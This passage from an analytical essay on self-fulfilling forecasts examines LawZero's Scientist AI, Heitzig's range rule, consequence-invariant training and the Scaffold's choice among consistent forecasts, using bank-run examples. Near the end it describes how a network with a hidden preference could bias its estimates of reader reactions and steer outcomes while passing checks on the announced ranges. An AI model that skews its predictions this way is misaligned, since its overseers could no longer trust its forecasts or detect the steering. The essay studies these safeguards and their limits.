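|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 only | 0.7 only |
| 2 | 0.246 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.718 |
| 3 | 0.195 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.155 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.759 |
| Limit | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Reaching the exact limit takes infinitely many stages, but an oracle that rounds the ends of the interval outwards to two decimal places finishes. Starting from 0.3, it reaches the interval from 0.10 to 0.30 at the sixth stage and stays there.

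Suppose the newspaper announces a 0.1 to 0.3 chance of a run and depositors react to the midpoint. The true chance is then f(0.2), or 0.158, which lies within the range. If everyone settled on 0.1 instead, the true chance would be 0.1, and if everyone settled on 0.3, it would be 0.246, both still within the range. The rule also gives an equivalent forecast if the question is about survival, because the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9.

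When a higher forecast lowers the chance of the event, the rule still produces an answer, but not the simple one. On the road where each ten points of forecast cut the chance of a jam by two points, suppose the baseline is 0.9. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, but a forecast of 0.9 would lower the chance to 0.78, so the smallest interval is 0.78 to 0.9.

### How much depends on the baseline

The baseline, rather than the oracle, now determines whether the forecast range includes 0.1 or 0.9. A bank with a baseline of 0.59 gets a range of 0.1 to 0.59, and a bank with 0.61 gets 0.61 to 0.9. If depositors react to midpoints, the true chances of a run are about 29% and 78%. Single forecasts reached by retraining would have produced 10% and 90%, so ranges make the jump smaller but don't remove it. Heitzig defends leaving out the equilibria on the other side of 0.6 on the grounds that someone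 who honestly starts from the baseline will never reach them.

That defence is reasonable if the baseline is a plain fact, but it may not be. Heitzig's f(∅) is the reaction to the oracle declining to answer. A bank might have a 30% chance of a run if no newspaper has ever covered it, but a 65% chance if a newspaper rates every other bank and leaves it blank. The first reading gives 0.1 to 0.3 and the second gives 0.65 to 0.9. Somebody has to decide which silence the baseline refers to, and at this bank that decision largely determines the result.

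Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. At the bank this is 0.1 to 0.9 for any baseline between those numbers, so estimating the baseline no longer matters much, but few people could use such a wide range. The depositor who should withdraw when the chance of a run exceeds 30% would stay if she read "0.1 to 0.3" and withdraw if she read "0.7 to 0.9". Neither "0.1 to 0.9" nor the "0.1 to 0.59" that the narrower rule gives for the bank near the boundary would help her decide. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision and lists it as an open question. Both are fixed in advance, so the developer makes the choice for everybody instead of the network.

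Heitzig's rule can produce an unnecessarily wide forecast even where only one accurate forecast exists. If half of the depositors react and the baseline is 0.3, the newspaper could announce 0.25, but under the rule it announces a range of 0.25 to 0.3.

### Readers who dislike a range

People may react to the width of a range as well as to the numbers in it. In Heitzig's startup example, ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4, whatever numbers the range contains. This breaks the second condition, which is why isolated points appear throughout the answer.

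The effect could be worse at a bank, because uncertainty itself may frighten depositors. Suppose they react to the midpoint of the range, but each ten percentage points of width add another ten to the chance of a run. From a baseline of 0.3, the reactions to single-number forecasts still extend the range down to 0.1. A published range of 0.1 to 0.3 then gives a chance of 0.158 plus 0.2, or about 0.36. That lies outside the range, so the range has to widen, which frightens depositors more, and the process ends only at 0.1 to 1. A newspaper that published this final range would make a run certain, and its forecast would be accurate because the range includes 1. If each ten points of width added only five, the range would stay at 0.1 to 0.3.

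The theorem explicitly assumes a condition that rules this problem out, and a developer can check whether the condition holds. But the check requires knowing how people respond to ranges, and people have far less experience with ranges than with single forecasts.

### Training without feedback about effects

LawZero relies on training to keep preferences out of its Scientist AI's neural network. The training must meet a requirement LawZero calls consequence-invariance, meaning that any signal used to adjust the network must not depend on the effects of its forecasts. The network learns from a fixed set of records and is scored only on how well its probabilities match what those records support.

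Bengio and colleagues give a formal version, which uses reshufflings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and keep the prior probability of every event the same, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Applying a reshuffling σ to a predictor Q gives another predictor, σQ. The training objective J must satisfy J(σQ) = J(Q), and each training step must be as likely to take σQ to σQ′ as to take Q to Q′. A reward for bringing about heads would break this rule, because swapping the labels would change the score. The reshufflings include swaps between self-consistent forecasts that are equally probable beforehand. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would count only if the prior treated them and everything that follows from them alike, which seems unlikely if the bank survives under one forecast and fails under the other.

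In practice the requirement excludes reinforcement learning on the effects of forecasts. It also excludes choosing among saved versions of a network by their errors after deployment, which can favour a score maximiser. Outcomes that follow a published forecast can enter the records only for a later round of training. The next network would then learn from runs that the last one caused, but this need not bring back the effects of repeated retraining if each record states what forecast people had seen. A run after an announcement of 0.9 is then evidence about f(0.9) and does not show what would have followed an announcement of 0.1.

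The network therefore learns f itself. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for different values of q. They say that answering these questions accurately is an open problem, because the records show at most one announcement for each case. Bengio and colleagues suggest building toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the records. They also plan to train the predictor from scratch on records that separate established facts from things people have said, so their argument does not cover forecasters built from today's language models.

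### Who picks among the consistent answers

The network gives one probability for each possible announcement q, so it never has to choose between forecasts. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the separate software around the network, which they call the Scaffold. The Scaffold searches for values of q that equal the network's estimate of what would follow from announcing q. If there are several, it can choose the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If there are none, it can announce the q closest to the network's estimate for that q. For the bank with the regulator, it would announce a forecast just under 0.5, and the true chance would then be 0.8. This suggests that Heitzig's set would serve readers better there.

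The preference for less harm works well at the newspaper's bank. If designers count a run as a harm, the Scaffold announces 0.1 whatever the baseline. The table compares the rules over a hundred banks that share the example's reaction function and have baselines spread evenly between 0 and 1. It assumes that depositors react to the midpoint of a range.

| Rule | Expected runs among 100 banks |
|---|---|
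| Publish nothing | 50 |
| Ground the forecast in the baseline | 48 |
| Announce the even-handed range | 48 |
| Announce the range from baseline to equilibrium | 45 |
| Repeated retraining from the baseline | 42 |
| Announce the self-fulfilling forecast with the least harm | 10 |

The rules that don't favour an outcome leave the banks about as fragile as before. Only the rule that openly favours an outcome prevents most of the runs. It does so by steering events, which is also what worries people about a hidden preference, but here humans have chosen the direction and can see it.

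The rule requires people to decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question that they do not resolve. Most people would agree about a bank run, but not about a startup whose success would ruin a competitor, and many ties may involve no harm on either side to compare. Readers also lose some information under the rule. Banks with baselines of 0.05 and 0.58 both get a forecast of 0.1, which is accurate for both but doesn't show how much closer the second bank came to a forecast of 0.9. Heitzig's ranges would show the difference.

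In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the consistent prediction that commits the least about the future. If that means the least confident forecast, it selects 0.6 at the bank, and 60 in a hundred banks would then suffer runs, so a rule that ignores consequences can still have bad ones. That forecast is also the most sensitive to mistakes about how readers react. If the network overestimates their reaction by one point, the middle fixed point moves by about four points, while the one at 0.1 moves by less than two. Heitzig proposes the smallest self-consistent set as the criterion for this step, but the Scaffold releases one output and this proposal produces a set.

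The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with releasing nothing. If a bank has a 0.3 chance of a run without a forecast, a forecast of 0.9 would raise the log-odds by about 3, so almost any sensible threshold would block it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding the forecast is the cautious option. However, depositors might work out that the newspaper omits only alarming forecasts, and they would then treat a missing forecast as an alarming one.

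### A learned network still does the computing

All of these rules still need the network to estimate how readers would respond to announcements. Heitzig would have the network predict f for hypothetical announcements and a separate search find the set of self-fulfilling forecasts. The network is then scored only on accuracy, as long as training sends no signal back through the search.

A network with a hidden preference could still bias its estimates. Suppose a bank has a baseline of 0.5. With honest estimates, the range is 0.1 to 0.5, and if depositors react to the midpoint, the chance of a run is about 25%. If the network overstated their reactions by four points throughout, the boundary between the two outcomes would move from 0.6 to about 0.43. The search would then return a range of 0.5 to 0.98, and the chance of a run would be about 76%. Since 76% lies within that range, someone who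 checked only the announced ranges would find nothing wrong.

A fixed rule is still an improvement on a free choice. A network that breaks its own ties can favour runs without making any error, but under a fixed rule it can favour them only by making a wrong prediction. It would predict an 80% chance of a run after such an announcement when the true figure was 76%, and the records of about a thousand similar banks would reveal the error.

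The protection is weaker for announcements the newspaper never makes, because no outcome follows them. The search above goes wrong because of the network's estimate of what would follow a single forecast of 0.5, and a newspaper that prints only ranges would never test that estimate. A developer could test it by publishing a few randomly chosen forecasts where little is at stake. But those forecasts would often be inaccurate by design, and readers who knew about them might trust the newspaper less, which would change the reactions the developer was trying to measure.
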